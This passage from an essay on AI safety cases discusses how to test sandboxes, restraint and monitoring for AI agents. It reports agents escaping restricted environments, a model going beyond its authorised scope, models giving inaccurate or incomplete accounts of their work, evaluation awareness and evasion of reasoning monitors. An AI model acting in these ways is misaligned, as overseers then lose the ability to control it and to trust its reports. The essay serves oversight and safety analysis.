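P(violation) = P(attempt) × P(barrier fails | attempt)

The 3,000 clean runs limit only the product. If the agent made no attempts, the barrier could be missing altogether and the record would look the same. If it made six attempts and the barrier stopped them all, the barrier's failure rate could still be as high as 39%. (The exact formula gives this figure, since the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such small numbers.)

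OpenAI's sandbox was in this position before the GitHub posting. The earlier models had a good record partly because they gave up, and that record made the sandbox look stronger than it was.

To check the barrier, the company should assume that the agent has no restraint. It can try every password and connection the agent has on a copy of the live database with the same settings. It can also ask a capable model to get through the barrier, provided that a second barrier protects anything real. If that model fails, this shows little about whether a more capable one would succeed. For this reason, OpenAI recommends testing its sandboxes with checkpoints, which are saved versions of the models still in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

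Using the models as testers has a weakness, because a model that might later use a gap to escape would have an incentive not to report it. The company can partly check for this by planting a few gaps and seeing whether the models report them. Human testers are another safeguard, though they may be slower and less thorough.

To check restraint, the company has to do the reverse and give the agent an opening that appears to work. For example, the agent might find a password in a settings file that seems to open the live database but leads to a decoy. GPT-6 Astra's system card includes a test of this type, in which the model must decline to exploit a *honeypot*, a deliberately tempting target, while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. That is a sensible place to test restraint, since difficult problems from the same benchmark preceded the Hugging Face attack. However, a model that has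 learned to suspect decoys may pass because of that suspicion rather than restraint, so a good result here is weaker evidence than a good result from the barrier test.

Detection also needs its own check. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the incident three minutes later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it then took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. Fast detection would not have prevented harm that took only an hour. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

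OpenAI also tested its improved monitoring on a simulation of the July attack. It reported that the system could have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Thirty hours is ample time to respond, even at September's speed. But the designers knew about the July attack when they improved the system, so the result shows that they fixed a known failure. It is much weaker evidence that the system would detect an attack that unfolds differently.

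### When the model changes

A record belongs to a particular model with a particular set of tools and instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but dropped the plan on 28 September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

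*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The regression was therefore more than bad luck, because the training that makes an agent more useful can also remove the habit of stopping that produced its predecessor's good record.

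A customer with 3,000 clean runs on GPT-6 Astra would have had none on GPT-6.1 Astra, despite the similar names. If a company had compiled its record from the agent's own summaries, the loss of honesty could also have made reported violations fall while the real number rose, so the record has to come from logs that the agent cannot edit.

Some of the evidence from the old model still applies to a new one. If the company has checked that the live database rejects every password the agent holds, that result holds for a new model with the same passwords. A sandbox that resisted the old model's attempts to get out needs another test, because the new model may be more skilled or more persistent. Evidence of the old model's restraint is the least likely to carry over. The company could start again with, for example, 300 representative runs in staging, which would give a bound of 1% if they were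 all clean, and widen the agent's access as the number of clean runs grew. OpenAI describes something similar for its own models, with a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to outside customers.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, reports the same tests of warnings and the honeypot for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the models whose resistance to jailbreaks had slipped, followed in November. They were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness. thezvi thinks similar alignment scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. Behaviour may have stayed the same, but he is right that a score is weaker evidence when the model is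 more likely to know it is being tested.

### What an argument for safety has to state

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries bring such evidence together in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Each argument applies only to its given context, so one about repairs in staging doesn't extend to billing.

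For an AI agent, the context includes the developer's assumption about what kind of agent it is. In the argument, the developer should state this assumption, give the evidence for it, describe what would happen if it were wrong, and say what observation would make them withdraw the argument. The bookings company might do this as follows.

| | Assuming a compliant agent | Assuming an adversary |
|---|---|---|
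| Evidence for the assumption | The agent stops in replays once it receives the missing information | None needed that it is hostile, but the company must justify the level of skill it assumes |
| Evidence that the safeguards work | Clean runs on typical jobs, with near misses counted | Failed attempts by testers who know the design |
| If the assumption is wrong | Notices fail; a backup restores the table but cannot recover copied card details | An honest agent may mistake a block for a fault, and useful work is lost |
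| The company withdraws the argument if | The agent breaks a rule it has acknowledged, or its model or tools change | A tester finds a gap, or a more skilled model arrives |

The day after OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra became public, the press covered a related proposal by the company, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September. In it, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier *reinforcement learning* run, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring unexpected behaviour. The proposal covers only training, so it would not have required a safety case for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to the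 public.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines do cover when to withdraw trust. They call for a prepared plan to pause every affected run if a discovery, such as a new security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, according to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. These commitments are better than a general promise to monitor, because an outsider with access to the records could check whether OpenAI kept them.

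The evidence about what kind of agent OpenAI has is still to come. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim, a clean record, is only as strong as the fourth, because a record showing no attempts would prove little if a model could plan subversion without revealing it. The fourth claim may be the hardest to defend, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

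A common objection to safety cases is that they create false confidence. The people who write them usually want the project to go ahead, and a long, clearly structured document can make a weak assumption look solid. If a case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, there is only about a 77% chance that all five are true, though a reader who checked each one might find nothing to object to. A safety case can also cover every risk it lists but omit the one that matters. thezvi has this worry about what he calls "the enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's guidelines. He thinks following them in full would be a great improvement but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

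The objection is a better reason to distrust a safety case that nobody has tried to refute than to avoid writing one, since a developer without a safety case still makes the same assumptions, and others have more trouble finding them. To address this, OpenAI's guidelines have another team member look for holes in the argument and write a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, because reviewers at the same level of management may face the same pressure to approve.
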